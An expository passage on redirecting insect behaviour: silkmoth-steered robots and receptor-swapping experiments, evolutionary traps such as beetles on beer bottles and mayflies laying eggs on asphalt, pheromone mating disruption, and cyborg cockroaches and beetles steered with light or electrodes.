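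Experiments can also test the answers as forecasts of what a moth will do. In *Targeted disruption of a single sex pheromone receptor gene*, Sakurai, Mitsuno and colleagues (2015) disabled the gene for the male's bombykol receptor by deleting 13 bases from it. These males did not flap their wings or walk in response to bombykol, even at a hundred times the dose that every normal male responds to. They also ignored live females in a wind tunnel. The table lists this result beside the 2011 experiment by Sakurai and colleagues, in which males with an added receptor courted in response to the scent of the diamondback moth.

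| Situation | Forecast if the moth seeks bombykol | Forecast if it seeks a female silkmoth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombykol but no female | goes to the source | goes to the source, then gives up | goes to the source and tries to mate |
| Live female, male without a working bombykol receptor | no response | approaches if it can sense her in any other way | no response |
| Diamondback scent, male with the added receptor | no response | no response | goes to the source and tries to mate |

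Assuming that the moth seeks offspring predicts its behaviour no better than assuming that it seeks a female. Assuming that it seeks bombykol works better but fails in the last row. The only description that fits all three results is that a male courts when its bombykol neurons fire.

None of this refutes Millikan, who knows that hoverflies chase pebbles. She and Neander are saying which responses count as mistakes. They would probably agree that courting diamondback scent is a mistake, but they disagree about responding to bombykol on paper, which Millikan would call a mistake and Neander would call correct.

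The immediate cause of a behaviour predicts an animal's next action better than the evolved function does, but the function still helps a designer by suggesting which checks the animal lacks. When the scent always came from a female, a male had little to gain from confirming that she was there. Collett and Land similarly argue that selection in the hoverfly favoured a fast response over a careful look at the target.

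### Three ways to redirect the drive

In the notation y = d(b(e(x))), a designer can redirect the moth by changing x, e or b.

The simplest method is to change x by putting the cue on the target, as the Tokyo researchers did when they placed scented paper in the tunnel. This can help when the designer knows what the target is but not where it will turn up. Gas companies add a strong-smelling compound to natural gas so that people will notice a leak, and a factory could in principle add bombykol to a tank so that a moth would detect one. But someone has to treat the target in advance, so this won't work for a buried survivor or a smuggler's parcel.

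Changing e means converting the target's own signal into the cue. In Shigaki and Ando's extended robot, an electronic odour sensor triggers a puff of bombykol. The original signal need not be a smell. A radio receiver could also trigger the puffs, though the encoder would probably have to break up a steady signal, because a moth in constant scent keeps surging. However, the machine can detect only what the electronic sensor detects, so it loses the moth's sensitivity and keeps only its way of searching. False alarms also do lasting harm, because repeated exposure to bombykol makes a moth less responsive.

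The third method changes b by giving the moth a different receptor. For the 2011 experiment, Sakurai and colleagues used a two-part genetic switch. One line of silkmoths carried an activator that works only in the bombykol neurons, and another carried the diamondback receptor gene, which stays off without the activator. Only offspring that inherited both parts made the new receptor. Control males, which had just one of the parts, did not respond to any diamondback scent.

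Males with both parts flapped their wings in response to the one diamondback component that fits the receptor, but not to the two others tested. After a single puff of it, they walked much as they did after bombykol. They made 8.75 turns on average, compared with 8.5 after bombykol, and walked 433 millimetres in 30 seconds, compared with 418, though this comparison used only four moths. The males also found live diamondback females and tried to mate with them.

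Each scent-sensitive hair on the male's antenna also contains a neuron for bombykal, a second substance that females release, which does not start courtship. In another control, the team put the diamondback receptor into these neurons instead, and none of the ten males tested responded to the diamondback scent. So a new receptor changes which substance makes a neuron fire, but not what the moth does when it fires.

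The new response was about ten times less sensitive than the response to bombykol, probably because the added gene was about ten times less active than the moth's own. Search times for the two scents were similar in the wind tunnel, but this is weak evidence about how well the moths would track a faint scent across a room, because the test used only six moths and they started 15 centimetres from the source.

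These males still responded to bombykol because the researchers had added a receptor without removing the old one. A robot steered by such a moth would leave the leak it was tracking to follow a female silkmoth. The 2015 experiment suggests a remedy. After disabling the bombykol receptor, the team used the same kind of two-part switch to put a working copy back, and the males responded to bombykol almost as sensitively as normal ones. Putting in the diamondback gene instead should make males follow only the diamondback scent, but neither experiment combined removing the old receptor with adding the new one.

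Sakurai and colleagues suggest that silkmoths given other receptors could find many kinds of odour source. For each one, the designer needs a receptor that binds the target substance, works with the silkmoth's own proteins, and does not respond to other substances in the air. Goal inheritance would then be partial, because the moth would have a new target but still respond to it as it would have to the old one, including by trying to mate with it.

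### The moth as a sensor

A designer can also use the moth only to detect the scent and let software do the searching. Horibe, Ando and Kanzaki (2021), in *Odor-searching Robot with Insect-behavior-based Olfactory Sensor*, put a silkmoth on a floating ball on a robot, much as in the moth-driven machine, but sent measurements of its steps to a laptop instead of using them to control the wheels. A program on the laptop used the way the moth was walking to detect whether it could smell bombykol.

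The program was a support vector machine, a standard machine-learning method that finds a boundary between two classes of examples. Its six inputs were the moth's forward speed and turning speed at the current moment, 200 milliseconds earlier and 400 milliseconds earlier. Fast, fairly straight walking suggests scent, and slow walking with sharp turns suggests clean air. Because moths differ, the researchers trained a separate classifier for each moth by giving the moth puffs of bombykol at known times, which took five minutes per moth.

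On average the classifiers recognised 90 per cent of the moments with scent and 73 per cent of those without, but only 57 per cent of their reports of scent were correct. If the false alarms came at random, this would be a serious problem in a real search, because in air that carried scent 1 per cent of the time, about 97 of every 100 reports would be false. But the sensor rarely reported scent when the researchers removed the source. Many of the false alarms probably came just after a real whiff, when the moth was still surging. These are much less harmful because the robot is already near the plume.

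The robot started 2.5 to 3 metres from the source, and a run succeeded if it came within 50 centimetres within five minutes. Horibe and colleagues tried two existing search programs. With *spiral surge*, the robot drives straight ahead while it detects scent and otherwise circles outwards. It reached the source in 11 of 12 runs, in a median of 128 seconds. With *hex-path*, a method for scents that spread slowly underground, the robot follows the sides of a hexagon and changes direction when the scent gets stronger. It succeeded in only 6 of 12 runs, but the successful runs took a median of 62 seconds. If the programs were equally reliable, a gap this large in the success rates would occur by chance about one time in fifteen. Every failure happened because the robot left the test area.

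Unlike the moth-driven robot, this one can start its search outside a plume, because its program moves it in a spiral until the moth smells something. It also handles delay better. The moth-driven robot performed worse when the delay exceeded 400 milliseconds. This robot's sensor lags about a second behind the scent, but a programmer can adjust the speed and turns of the search to compensate.

On the other hand, the designer gives up the search strategy that made the moth attractive as a controller. In preliminary tests with an ordinary gas sensor, the same two programs found a source of ethanol in all ten runs, so a moth is unnecessary if a good electronic sensor for the substance exists. Horibe and colleagues concede that some newer electronic sensors are about as fast as an insect's antenna, but they think the insect still has the advantage in selectivity and sensitivity. About 170 molecules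 of bombykol are enough to start a silkmoth searching.

### Limits, priorities and stopping

Redirecting the drive lets a designer specify one kind of objective, which is to go to the source of a signal. The target has to emit the cue, or something that a sensor or a new receptor can convert into the cue. Most real tasks also include instructions that can't be expressed as a smell to follow.

Suppose the robot must stay out of a certain room. The moth cannot take this into account, so the designer has to build the restriction into the decoder, for example as a rule that the motors stop at the doorway. The moth's steps would then no longer move the robot, and its responses to the scent might keep it at the doorway for as long as the scent came from inside the room.

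Making the moth prioritise one substance over another is harder. If one leak is dangerous and another is harmless, the designer could give the moth receptors for both substances, but both would make the same neurons fire. A tenfold difference in sensitivity, like the one between bombykol and the diamondback scent, would not rank them reliably, because a strong source of the less effective substance can produce the same firing as a weak source of the other. A classifier that reads the moth's walking has the same problem, since both substances would produce the same walk.

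In all these experiments, the researchers stopped the robot themselves, ending a run once it was close enough to the source. Left alone, the moth would have tried to mate with the scented paper. A written search program can include a rule for stopping, but the rule needs information to act on. The moth's behaviour indicates only that there is scent here now, not how far away the source is or whether the robot has already found it.

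## Why animals respond to the wrong things in new environments

A silkmoth that tries to mate with scented paper makes a kind of mistake that ecologists often see in wild animals. Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman (2002), in *Ecological and evolutionary traps*, described an *evolutionary trap* as a situation in which a cue no longer predicts the outcome it used to predict, so an animal relying on it makes a bad choice. If the choice is about where to live, they called the situation an *ecological trap*.

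The scented paper is a new object carrying an old cue. A trap can also arise when the cue stays where it was and the outcome changes. In *How to disarm an evolutionary trap*, Robertson and Blumstein (2019) give the example of Andean bears, which still prefer good habitat where poachers now hunt the bears. To show that a trap exists, they ask for evidence that animals like the bad option at least as much as the alternatives, and that those choosing it survive or reproduce less well. The trap is *severe* if the animals prefer the bad option. In a search of 594 papers, they found clear evidence of traps for 100 species.

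The silkmoth experiments suggest that designers need to know the cue rule (which physical signals trigger the response) as well as the drive's evolved function to foresee such mistakes. Four well-studied cases in other insects are a harder test of this idea, partly because biologists had the rule wrong in one of them for a long time.

### Beetles on beer bottles

Male giant jewel beetles recognise females by their size, red-brown colour and bumpy surface. In 1983 the entomologists Gwynne and Rentz described males mounting "stubbies", short brown beer bottles with a band of small bumps around the base. After finding several males on discarded bottles, they put four stubbies side by side on open ground. Two had attracted beetles within half an hour. Six males mounted the bottles in all, and none left until removed by the researchers, according to KUNC's *The love that dared not speak its name*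 (2013). Another male held on to its bottle while ants bit its genitals.

Knowing that this drive's function is to find a mate wouldn't help anyone predict that glass would attract the beetles. It would even suggest that a male should give up after a minute or two. The cue rule is more useful for prediction, since anyone who knew it could have identified the stubbies in a rubbish dump as a risk. But Gwynne and Rentz found the failure first and worked out the rule from it. Four bottles of the same design also can't show which features mattered. The best evidence on that came later, when the manufacturer removed the bumps and, as Robertson and Blumstein report, the males went back to females.

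The males on the bottles had been ignoring real females nearby. A cue that produces a stronger response than the natural one is a *supernormal stimulus*. The idea comes from Niko Tinbergen, a founder of the study of animal behaviour. *Fluorescent proteins function as a prey attractant* describes two of the classic results. Herring gull chicks, which peck at a parent's bill to get food, responded more strongly to a false beak with an exaggerated red spot than to a realistic one. Adult birds preferred to sit on a giant cube-shaped "egg" of the wrong colour.

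Such preferences make sense if a response grows with the strength of the cue and selection never limited it. A male beetle that prefers larger females may have more offspring, because larger females tend to lay more eggs. No female is as large as a bottle, so a male whose preference stopped rising at the size of the largest female would have had no advantage over one whose preference kept rising.

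This also suggests that we might predict how an animal will respond to a cue outside the natural range by finding the direction of its preference and extending it. The results are mixed. Tinbergen and Perdeck reported in 1950 that herring gull chicks pecked more at a long, thin red rod with white bands than at a model of the parent's bill. But in *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks at Models of the Parental Head*, Hailman showed cardboard models to chicks of a related species, and they did not prefer the long, thin bill. The effect of the red spot on the bill is also less straightforward than textbooks suggest. In *Tinbergen revisited* (2009), ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues repeated the work on the spot's colour and pointed out that in Tinbergen's original data, chicks had pecked more at a black spot than a red one.

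A more recent failed prediction involves the common cuckoo, which lays its eggs in other birds' nests. *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* reports that male barn swallows brought food less often when they heard recordings of begging cuckoo chicks, although the researchers had expected the opposite. Females also fed less often, but only when the recorded cuckoos had grown up with one of the cuckoo's usual hosts. So knowing which cue matters isn't always enough to predict how an animal will respond to an exaggerated version of it.

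### The share of approaches that reach the target

How often an animal ends up at the wrong thing depends on its surroundings as well as its cue rule. Suppose it meets N objects, of which a fraction p are true targets. It approaches a fraction h of the true targets and a fraction f of everything else. It therefore makes hpN correct approaches and f(1 − p)N mistaken ones, and the share of its approaches that reach the right target is

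share = hp / (hp + f(1 − p))

In an environment where half the objects are true targets (p = 0.5), an animal might approach 90 per cent of the targets (h = 0.9) and 5 per cent of the other objects (f = 0.05). The share of approached objects that are true targets is then 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.025), or about 95 per cent. Adding decoys that carry the cue could reduce the true targets to one object in twenty (p = 0.05) and lead the animal to approach 90 per cent of the wrong objects too (f = 0.9). The share would then fall to 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.855), or 5 per cent.

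The animal follows the same rule in both places, and still approaches nine out of ten true targets. To see what went wrong, it helps to write the result as odds:

correct : mistaken = (h / f) × (p / (1 − p))

The first factor, which measures how well the cue separates targets from other things, drops from 18 to 1 when the decoys arrive. The second, which measures how common targets are, drops from 1 to 1/19. Either change alone would have brought the share down to about half. When f equals h, the share is p, so the animal does no better than by approaching objects at random. With a supernormal decoy, f is larger than h and the animal does worse than random.

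Tests with true targets measure only h. Fourteen moths steered the Tokyo robot to the scent of a female, which is good evidence that silkmoths respond to that scent but doesn't show what else they would follow. To estimate the share in a new place, a designer also has to show the animal many things it should ignore and find out how common those things are in that place.

Selection does not necessarily make f small. In signal detection theory, which deals with decisions based on uncertain cues, a more cautious animal makes fewer mistaken approaches but misses more true targets. If missing a mate reduces a male's reproductive success far more than a wasted chase does, selection should favour males that chase readily. *Enhancing the ecological realism of evolutionary mismatch theory* (Pollack, Munson and colleagues, 2022) uses signal detection theory to predict which animals will fall for traps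 and how badly. A low threshold for responding that did little harm when decoys were rare can become very harmful when they are common.

Farmers exploit this in a method called *mating disruption*, releasing a synthetic version of the pest's sex pheromone throughout a crop so that males fail to find females. Robertson (2017) considers deliberately set evolutionary traps an effective kind of pest control that can target one species. *Latest Developments in Insect Sex Pheromone Research and Its Application* estimates that mating disruption covered 770,000 hectares in 2010.

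In the simplest case, called competitive attraction, the dispensers compete with females by drawing males along false trails. If a dispenser is as attractive as a female, the females' share of the males' visits is p = F / (F + D), where F is the number of females and D the number of dispensers. Ten females among ninety dispensers therefore receive a tenth of the visits. *Biological Control of a Phytosanitary Pest (Thaumatotibia leucotreta)* reports that in South African orange orchards, dispensers with the false codling moth's pheromone reduced fruit infestation by 55 per cent in an orchard with many of the moths and by 75 per cent in another trial.

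Mating disruption is good evidence for the value of a cue rule, because growers choose the chemical in advance and expect a particular failure. They could not have worked out what to put in the dispensers just from knowing that males look for females. However, the method can also work because heavy exposure to pheromone leaves males unable to smell it normally. In that case h and f both fall, and the share in the formula may not change, even though hardly any males arrive anywhere.

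How male moths respond to a very high concentration of pheromone depends partly on the species. According to *Potential of an Attractive High-Rate Navel Orangeworm (Lepidoptera: Pyralidae) Pheromone Dispenser*, male codling moths can still head for a female after such exposure, whereas oriental fruit moths respond differently. In trials on a strawberry pest, *Induced allopatry as main mechanism explaining trap catch reduction* attributes the drop in trap catches mainly to the pheromone keeping males and females in different places. *Evaluation of Mating Disruption for Suppression of Plodia interpunctella Populations* found a pattern in shops that fits competitive attraction, though it compared the treated shops with the same shops before treatment, not with untreated shops at the same time. A grower can therefore predict that fewer moths will mate without being able to predict where the males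 will go.

### Mayflies on an asphalt road

Mayflies lay their eggs in water, which they find by a property of light that people can't normally see. Light reflected from a smooth, dark surface is *polarised*, meaning its waves vibrate mostly in one direction. Light reflected from a lake or river is polarised horizontally, and asphalt, glass and black plastic can polarise light in the same way.

In *Lamp-Lit Bridges as Dual Light-Traps for the Night-Swarming Mayfly, Ephoron virgo*, Szaz, Horvath and colleagues (2015) studied a bridge over the Danube in northern Hungary. The adults of this mayfly emerge on late summer evenings, mate above the river and die by morning. Before laying, the females fly upstream, which offsets the downstream drift of eggs and larvae. At the bridge, they flew up to the lamps, and many laid their eggs on the dry asphalt, where eggs do not hatch. The eggs and dead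 mayflies formed a layer several centimetres thick, and about 99 per cent of the dead were female.

To test the cue, the researchers placed two lights of equal intensity above the river, one horizontally polarised and one unpolarised. They took 1,500 photographs on four evenings and counted about 150,000 mayflies. The polarised light attracted five to ten times as many as the unpolarised one. They then measured the light from each part of the bridge. They assumed that a mayfly takes a surface for water if more than 15 per cent of the light it reflects is polarised and the direction of polarisation is within 10 degrees of horizontal. The asphalt met both conditions, at dusk and under the lamps. The pale concrete pavement beside it did not, and females did not lay eggs there.

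Someone who knew only that mayflies lay eggs in water would hardly expect them to choose a road directly above a river. Someone who also knew the cue rule and had a suitable camera could have marked the dangerous surfaces in advance. Szaz and colleagues made their measurements after seeing the swarms, though, so their map of the bridge explains the failure rather than predicting it. Their rule is also incomplete, because females kept landing on the layer of dead mayflies even though it destroyed the polarisation of the asphalt under it. The layer was thickest directly under the lamps, so brightness probably mattered as well.

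Remedies are a better test, because someone has to predict their effect before trying them. In *Bioreplicated coatings for photovoltaic solar panels nearly eliminate light pollution*, researchers gave a black surface the texture of a rose petal, which scatters light and leaves little of it polarised. Mayflies of another species landed often on smooth black plastic, less often on the textured surface under glass, and hardly ever on the textured surface without glass, although it was also black. Robertson and Blumstein describe two other successful remedies. White grid lines stopped solar panels from attracting water insects, and lamps at the base of a bridge kept mayflies near the river, where their eggs could survive.

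### Insects at lamps

Szaz and colleagues gave the usual explanation that the mayflies flew up to the lamps because night-flying insects navigate by the moon and mistake a lamp for it. An insect can fly straight by keeping the distant moon at a constant angle, but if it does the same with a nearby lamp, it flies in a spiral. Other biologists thought that insects head for light as they would for a gap in the leaves, or that the light blinds them.

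Fabian, Sondhi and colleagues (2024), in *Why flying insects gather at artificial light*, found that none of these explanations fits how insects fly near a lamp. They made 477 recordings in Costa Rica with pairs of high-speed cameras. Few of the insects flew straight at the lamp. Instead, they circled it, climbed steeply until they stalled, or turned upside down above it and fell. In the laboratory, the team glued tiny reflective markers to dragonflies and moths to track which way their backs faced. On a scale where 1 means the back tilts directly towards the lamp and −1 directly away, the four main species scored between 0.79 and 0.84, while one of the dragonfly species scored 0.17 in the dark.

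One explanation for why insects circle lamps is that a flying insect stays upright by keeping its back towards the brightest part of its surroundings, which has almost always been the sky. Near a lamp, this reflex tilts the insect sideways. Its wings push roughly in the direction of its back, so the tilt keeps turning it towards the lamp and it flies in circles. Above the lamp, the same reflex flips it over.

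The team tested this against the moon theory by switching between two lamps while an insect was circling one of them. An insect using a lamp as a compass should keep it on the same side of its body. But in 25 of the 37 recordings in which the insect began to circle the second lamp, it changed direction, so that the light was on its other side. The team also simulated 300 flights with the reflex, in which the insects typically stayed around the lamp. Without the reflex, they flew away at a median of 1.85 metres per second.

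The most useful test for prediction involved a white sheet. When the team lit the sheet on the ground, insects flying over it flipped and crashed. When they stretched it overhead and lit it from below, insects flew along underneath without trouble. The reflex explains both results, whereas insects attracted to light would be expected to fly up to the overhead sheet.

People have trapped insects with lamps since about 1 AD. They could predict that a lamp would collect insects because they had seen it happen, whether or not they knew what rule the insects were following. A wrong rule may fit one position of the lights but fail for another, so it becomes a problem when someone changes the arrangement. Anyone who uses light to steer an insect, as Hertz did with the cockroach, faces this risk.

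Even the new rule does not explain every case. Three oleander hawkmoths made 71 flights in the laboratory without circling the lamps, yet lamps outdoors readily trap this species. Vinegar flies were also unaffected. Fabian and colleagues do not know why insects fail to tilt towards the moon, and they did not test whether lamps attract insects from far away. In an earlier experiment they cite, only 2 of 50 moths released 85 metres from a lamp ended their flight there, so lamps may mostly catch insects that are already passing.

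If their explanation is right, a lamp is an unusual evolutionary trap, because the usual definition requires a preference and an insect circling a lamp may have no preference for being there. The target-share formula doesn't apply either, because the insect isn't approaching a target, even a false one. An observer who said the insect was seeking light would be attributing to it a goal it doesn't have.

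Biologists may have misidentified other cue rules in the same way. Robertson and Blumstein note that people often don't know which cues an animal uses, and that some cues can't be detected by human senses or by biologists' equipment. *Evolutionary traps as keys to understanding behavioral maladaptation* (2016) describes the sensory and mental mechanisms behind traps as poorly understood. Knowing the cue rule makes prediction much easier, but in most species nobody knows it well, and researchers often start looking for it because of a failure.

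### Learning and evolving out of a trap

A cue rule can also go out of date because the animal changes. The animal could in principle learn to ignore decoys, which would lower f and leave h unchanged. *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* explains why animals often fail to learn this. The animal has to perceive the cue, respond to it, experience the outcome and adjust its behaviour, and a problem at any step prevents learning. Fathead minnows in cloudy water, for instance, can't see a new predator well enough to learn to avoid it.

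Some animals die before they can correct a mistake. The Danube mayflies died within about fifteen minutes of laying their eggs on the road. Others never find out that they made a mistake. A frog that leaves a pond after laying, for example, isn't there when the pond dries up. Lake sturgeon time their spawning by water temperature and the phases of the moon, and climate change is making these cues less reliable. In the experiments reported in *Mismatch in Chronology of Environmental Cues That Initiate Spawning Increases Predation Risk*, the harm fell on the larvae, which predators ate.

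Learning can even create a trap. Gannets learn to follow fishing boats because discarded fish are easy to get, but these fish are poor food for their chicks. To escape the trap, the birds would have to learn to avoid something that rewards them every time.

When an animal does get useful feedback, it can improve quickly. In *The reliability of environmental cues shape learning and selection against deleterious alleles*, female seed beetles made five consecutive runs in search of uninfested seeds on which to lay their eggs. They found the seeds more often in later runs, and improved fastest when a reliable cue marked the right patch.

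This weakens the claim that knowing a behaviour's function doesn't help to predict it. An inexperienced animal's cue rule predicts its first response to a decoy, but may not predict its twentieth well. If the animal is looking for food and can tell whether it has eaten, someone who knew only the function might correctly predict that it will eventually end up where the food is. Knowing the function helps less with the gannets, whose behaviour follows what rewards the parent rather than what feeds the chick.

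Schlaepfer, Sherman and colleagues (2005), in *Introduced species as evolutionary traps*, discuss how native species can adjust to an introduced species by evolving as well as by learning. But a population may die out before it adapts, and Robertson and Blumstein report that a trap wiped out a population of Edith's checkerspot butterfly. Thakur and Peichel (2026), in *How ecology can trap evolution under climate change*, propose that disrupted cues can also steer a species' evolution towards traits that only seem to suit its new conditions, a pattern they call the Decoy. They offer it as a framework for predicting such cases, but it still needs testing.

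Evolution is too slow to correct a moth's mistakes during an afternoon of driving a robot. Repeated exposure makes a silkmoth less responsive, but this helps little, because a female and a piece of scented paper attract it with the same molecule. Its rates of response to the two, h and f, should therefore fall together, and the moth gets no better at telling them apart.

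## Steering insects with light and electrodes

Light avoidance looks easier to use for steering than mate-seeking, because a designer can switch on a lamp wherever it would help. Garnet Hertz, then a graduate student at the University of California, Irvine, used it in three cockroach-driven robots built in 2004 and 2005.

### A cockroach behind a ring of lights

In *Cockroach Controlled Mobile Robot*, Velcro holds a Madagascar hissing cockroach on a modified computer trackball, and the insect's steps drive the wheels much as the silkmoth's do. When the robot nears an obstacle on the left, for example, distance sensors at the front switch on a light facing the insect from that side. The cockroach should then turn right, towards the dark, and take the robot with it. The robot has no onboard computer, so nothing else will steer it away if the cockroach ignores the light.

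The first version could not reverse, and the lights did not steer it consistently. Hertz rebuilt it in spring 2005 with a reverse drive, eight sensors instead of four, and domes that blocked other light. The third version, from August 2005, had large green light panels. Hertz reports inconsistent steering in all three versions. These are an artist's observations from demonstrations, in which an insect typically spent 10 to 20 minutes on the robot, and Hertz gives no success rate. Still, the problem persisted after two rebuilds, so better electronics alone would probably not have fixed it.

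Nobody tested the causes, but one likely reason is that light was not the only thing affecting the cockroach's behaviour. An insect that has just been handled and fastened to a ball may run from the handling, or it may stand still. Hissing cockroaches often stand still. Varnon (2025), in *Habituation but not classical conditioning of the disturbance hiss*, put 80 of them in small runways with a drop of scent at each end, and more than half did not move in five minutes. Even a cockroach that does flee the light may run straight ahead into the wall.

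The lights were also a poor copy of the natural cue. Hertz had in mind the cockroach that runs under the refrigerator when someone turns on the kitchen light. That cockroach is lit from overhead and has a dark gap within reach, while the one on the robot is lit by a panel in front of it and has nowhere to hide. If the robot meets a wall head-on, lights probably come on at both sides, leaving neither side darker. A real wall often casts shade, so a cockroach has little natural reason to treat a bright patch as an obstacle.

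*Shade Response in the Escape Behavior of the Cockroach, Periplaneta americana* (Okada and Toh, 1998) reports that American cockroaches stop running once they have hidden under a dark shelter. A cockroach on a trackball can never reach a shelter. If hissing cockroaches behave similarly, the insect might keep running after the lights go off, or it might mistake the sudden darkness for shelter and stop, leaving the robot stopped beside the wall.

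A free cockroach feels a wall with its antennae. With the insect fastened to the robot, the wheels or frame reached the wall first, so only the lights could signal that it was there. The lights also stayed in the same place relative to the cockroach's eyes as it turned, so it got no sign that the turn was working until the sensor stopped detecting the wall.

### Ultraviolet light in one eye

University of Osaka's *Light-Driven Cockroach Cyborgs Navigate Without Wires or Surgery* (2025) suggests that light works better on a cockroach that walks freely. Keisuke Morishima's team fitted cockroaches with a small helmet that shines ultraviolet light into either eye, and the insect turns away from the lit side. When a sensor in a backpack detects that the insect has stopped walking, the light comes on to get it moving again. Only 18.7 per cent of the recorded movements needed the light, and the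 insects made the rest on their own.

In a maze-like arena, 94 per cent of the equipped insects escaped, compared with 24 per cent of ordinary cockroaches. The announcement does not give the number of insects, so it is hard to judge how reliable these percentages are. It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from steering. If the ordinary cockroaches failed mainly because they stopped walking, a light that only got them moving again would have raised the escape rate without steering them. A control group with the light shone into a randomly chosen eye would separate the two effects.

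*Foundational Mechanisms of Visual-Perception Control in Cyborg Insects Using UV Stimulation* (2026) provides more direct evidence of steering. Light in one eye made cockroaches turn toward the opposite side, and they turned further when the light blinked 100 times a second than when it blinked 20 times a second. This experiment used three cockroaches, with 15 trials per condition. A person operating the lights also guided three cockroaches along an S-shaped path, five times each.

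These results help narrow down what went wrong for Hertz. The helmet turns with the insect's head, so its light stays on the same eye however far the insect turns, much as on the robot. That alone therefore can't make the steering fail. The colour may matter, since cockroaches avoid ultraviolet especially strongly, but the biggest difference may be the task. A free cockroach can feel its way along a wall, so the light only has to get it moving again in roughly the right direction, whereas Hertz's lights had to prevent the collision.

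The same rule, that insects flee bright light, would fail with some other insects. According to *Light-Guided Cyborg Beetles*, the scarab beetle *Endebius florensis* walks towards blue light and away from yellow. A backpack with blue lights turned these beetles towards the lit side, rather than away from it, by more than 60 degrees within seconds.

### Where the electrodes go

Most cyborg insects carry electrodes instead of lamps. *Cyborg Moth Flight Control Based on Fuzzy Deep Learning* traces the modern field to Holzer and Shimoyama, who built a backpack that made a cockroach follow a black line. Two light sensors detected the line, and a program corrected the insect's course with electrical stimulation.

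Many designs stimulate a sense organ. A cockroach uses its antennae to feel for obstacles and its *cerci*, two short appendages at its rear, to detect touch and moving air. A pulse to the right antenna probably resembles contact on the right, and the insect turns left. In the notation y = d(b(e(x))), the electrode supplies the stimulus u, and the cockroach's nervous system still determines the response. A pulse to a muscle acts later in the chain and makes the muscle contract regardless of what the animal was about to do, though the animal can still react to the result.

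| Part stimulated | Usual result |
|---|---|
| One antenna (cockroach) | turn to the opposite side |
| One cercus (cockroach) | turn to the opposite side |
| Both cerci (cockroach) | start walking or speed up |
| Membrane behind the head shield, one side (cockroach) | foreleg on that side contracts, and the insect turns |
| The same membrane, across both sides (cockroach) | both forelegs contract, and the insect slows down |
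| Basalar flight muscle, one side (beetle) | larger wingbeat, turn to the opposite side |
| Third axillary flight muscle, one side (beetle) | smaller wingbeat, turn to the same side |
| Subalar flight muscles, both sides (beetle) | nose up, braking and climbing |

Lin, Vuong and colleagues (2024), in *Cyborg Insect Factory*, chose to implant the electrodes in the membrane behind the cockroach's head shield, partly because a robot arm can reach it. Implanting them there also leaves the antennae intact, so the insect can still use them to find its way around obstacles. A structure with two rods holds the anaesthetised insect and lifts the edge of the shield. A camera locates the edge, and the arm inserts the electrodes and clips on the backpack. The process takes 68 seconds, compared with more than an hour by hand.

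After a 0.4-second pulse, five machine-assembled insects turned an average of 70.9 degrees left or 79.5 degrees right. Hand-assembled insects averaged 68.0 and 82.6 degrees, a difference chance could easily explain. The braking pulse slowed the machine-assembled insects from 6.3 to 2.0 centimetres per second. Each insect received each type of pulse only five times, so the experiment is good evidence that the assembly works, but weak evidence of how the insects would respond by the fiftieth pulse. The published version, *Cyborg insect factory* (Lin, Vuong and colleagues, 2025), added steering along an S-shaped path.

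Vo-Doan, Dung and Sato (2021), in *Braking and Body Angles Control of an Insect-Computer Hybrid Robot*, looked for a way to slow a beetle 6 to 8 centimetres long in flight. Earlier studies had already turned such beetles by stimulating the basalar and third axillary muscles. The team first held beetles in place in front of moving stripes that simulated slowing down, and found that the subalar muscle fired more often. They then released beetles in a flight arena and used a Wii game controller to trigger half-second trains of pulses to that muscle.

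Stimulating both subalar muscles made the beetles pitch up, slow down and rise. Stimulating only one made the beetles turn and roll towards the opposite side. The team tracked 14 beetles with cameras over about 1,200 trials, and another 10 with motion sensors over about 1,060 trials.

Raising the pulse frequency from 63 to 100 pulses per second increased the beetles' average turn from 2 to 17 degrees. But the rank correlation between frequency and turn was only 0.26, so frequency accounted for roughly 7 per cent (0.26 squared) of the variation in the ranked turns. An operator can therefore predict the average effect of a stronger command much better than the effect of any single command. Vo-Doan and colleagues also excluded camera recordings in which a beetle turned faster than 500 degrees per second, because the cameras could not measure such turns accurately. Beetles make sudden turns on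 their own, so the camera results omit some of the moments when steering would be hardest.

### A program that decides when to stimulate

A program that steers towards a target has to decide at every moment whether the insect needs a pulse. Tran-Ngoc, Le and colleagues (2021), in *Insect-Computer Hybrid System for Autonomous Search and Rescue Mission*, compared two such programs on the same five hissing cockroaches. The simpler one works as follows:

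1. If the insect has reached the target, end the run.
2. Otherwise, compare the direction the insect is facing with the direction of the target.
3. If the difference is above a threshold, stimulate the cercus on the side opposite the required turn (the left cercus for a right turn).
4. If the difference is below the threshold, leave the insect alone and let it walk.

The program has no map and no obstacle sensor. With obstacles 1.5 centimetres high, about as tall as the insect, the program succeeded in 48 of 49 runs. In 35 of the successful runs, the cockroach climbed straight over the first obstacle. In another 12 it walked along the edge before climbing, and in one it walked along the edge without climbing.

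With walls 10 centimetres high, 37 of 49 runs failed. In 17 of the failures, the cockroach was stuck against a wall while the program kept stimulating it to turn. In 16, it had turned to face the target, so the program switched off the stimulation, and the insect stayed where it was. In the remaining four, the cockroach kept backing away from a wall and the program kept turning it towards the wall again, until the time limit of 100 seconds.

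The second program checks for these failures. While it is steering, it measures how fast the insect is turning. Slow turning suggests that a wall is in the way, so the program stops the turn command and stimulates both cerci, which makes the insect dash forward. While it is not steering, it measures walking speed and stimulates both cerci if the insect is slowing to a halt. With this program, 94 per cent of runs among the tall walls succeeded, and the average time fell from 49 to 34 seconds. In the three failed runs, a dash carried the insect past an opening and it ran out of time.

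The improvement from 24 to 94 per cent is too large to attribute to a few lucky runs. But the 49 runs came from only five insects, and because cockroaches differ, they are less informative than runs by 49 different insects would be. The useful prediction in the second program was that a cockroach would usually fail by standing still, which a speed sensor could detect. Tran-Ngoc and colleagues could not predict which way it would go at a wall.

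*Fully Implanted Miniature Radio Controller Boosts Cyborg Insect Mobility in Challenging Terrains* describes a similar rule, under which the controller stimulates the cerci when the insect's average speed over the last three seconds falls below 5 millimetres per second. The light helmet also acts only after the insect stops, so much of what people call steering a cockroach is keeping it moving.

### When the insect stops responding

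*Habituation*, the weakening of a response to a repeated stimulus, affects hissing cockroaches, the species that most of these projects use. In another experiment, Varnon tapped 80 of them near the cerci with a thin wire, 14 times each at six-minute intervals. The proportion that hissed fell from 47.5 per cent at the first tap to 8.75 per cent at the last. The proportion that stepped forward also fell, which is more worrying for steering. When Varnon picked the insects up afterwards, 31.25 per cent hissed, so tiredness can't explain the whole decline. About a fifth of the insects never hissed at all.

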